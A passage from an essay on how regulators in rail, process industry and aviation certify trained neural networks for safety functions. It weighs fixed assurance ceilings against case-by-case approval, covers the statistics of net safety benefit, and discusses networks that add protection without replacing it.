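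| Control behind protection | Open at basic integrity if protection contains every dangerous failure; otherwise discouraged | Open, with evidence that protection is independent and reliable enough | Open up to DAL C, sometimes with a monitor and backup |
| Protection itself | Discouraged at SIL 1 to 4; needs a justification that the assessor accepts | No established route for most networks; needs full IEC 61508 evidence or an accepted justification | Closed at DAL A and B |

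In all three industries, the requirements are stricter the closer a function is to protection, which supports the placement explanation. But placement alone can't explain the last row, because authorities accept conventional software for protection. The difference there must come from the evidence developers can offer.

### Fixed limits or approval case by case

A fixed limit is easy to apply. A company knows before it spends money that EASA won't accept a network at level A, and the agency doesn't need specialists to examine applications it would have to reject. A limit also protects officials from commercial pressure, because an agency that has worked with a manufacturer on one network for five years may find it hard to refuse approval.

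EASA's ceiling relies on the severity of a function's failures being classified correctly. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS that could push the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", the class that corresponds to level C. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Two crashes then killed 346 people. MCAS was conventional software, but EASA's ceiling would have allowed a learned function with the same mistaken rating.

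The limit also excludes from level B both a camera network that nobody can specify and a network with five inputs, a complete specification and a proof that it meets that specification. Case-by-case approval could refuse the first and accept the second. Waiting for more experience with networks at level C may not solve this, because it would provide little evidence of whether a proof would be convincing at level B. Somebody has to try a network at level B, at least in a research project or in shadow operation.

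Refusing a learned system can lead to more crashes than approving it. Suppose that a certain kind of crash happens 10 times in 10 million one-hour flights, and that a learned warning system would prevent five of these crashes but cause one new one. That would leave six crashes, a 40% reduction. In a conventional assessment, the authority would count only the new crash and refuse the system, because the crash's rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour is 100 times the target for catastrophic failures. On a network with 10 million such flights a year, each year of refusal would mean four more crashes.

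Aviation has already accepted TCAS, which the FAA expected to cause some near-collisions while preventing far more. EASA's proposed "net safety benefit" would make this trade-off explicit, but it would not help the warning system in the example, because the proposal excludes the most catastrophic failures.

That exclusion is easier to defend once the uncertainty is included, because nobody would know that the system causes only one crash. Its benefit is relatively easy to estimate, since developers can replay past accidents and check whether it would have given a warning. The harm is harder to estimate because it comes from rare failures that nobody has seen yet. After a million flights without a crash caused by the system, the true rate could still be as high as 30 in 10 million at 95% confidence, six times the number of crashes prevented.

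To show that the system prevents more crashes than it causes, the developers would need about 6 million flights without a crash that it caused. Confirming the usual target would take 3 billion, or 500 times as many, so direct evidence is far more realistic when the requirement is a net benefit. Six million flights is still a lot for a new product, since a fleet of 100 aircraft flying four times a day would take 41 years to complete them.

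Shadow operation could provide some of these flights without risk and show how often the system would have given a false warning. But it can't show how pilots would react, and TCAS failed to prevent the Überlingen collision because of how pilots reacted. People may also become less attentive once they rely on a system, which would reduce its benefit.

A fair comparison also has to include conventional software. If conventional software could prevent four of the ten crashes without causing any, six would remain, as with the network, but with much less uncertainty. The argument for accepting a learned system is strongest where no conventional system can do the job, such as recognising people in camera images.

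For such tasks, regulators can often get much of the benefit by letting the network add protection but not remove any. For example, a train could have a camera network that can apply the brake but never release it, while the driver remains responsible for watching the track. If the network misses someone, the passengers and the person on the track are no worse off than today, provided the driver stays as attentive as before. If it brakes for a shadow, the train stops unnecessarily and standing passengers may fall. Engineers still have to assess those risks, but they don't have to claim that the network almost never misses anyone. Automatic emergency braking in cars already works this way, using learned vision while the driver remains responsible.

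On a driverless line, the same network would watch the track in place of the driver. Every miss would then count against the safety target, and the evidence that sufficed for an additional brake would no longer be enough. If regulators set limits by whether a network adds to existing protection or replaces it, they could allow the useful first case without allowing the second. Neither SILs nor EASA's levels of authority make this distinction directly, although a good safety analysis would reveal it.

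British law also gives operators a reason not to treat refusing a learned system as the safe choice, because it requires them to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. If a learned system would clearly make a plant safer at a reasonable cost, an operator might have to justify leaving it out. So far, the uncertainty about trained networks makes this easy to justify, but it will become harder with small networks that engineers can prove are safe.
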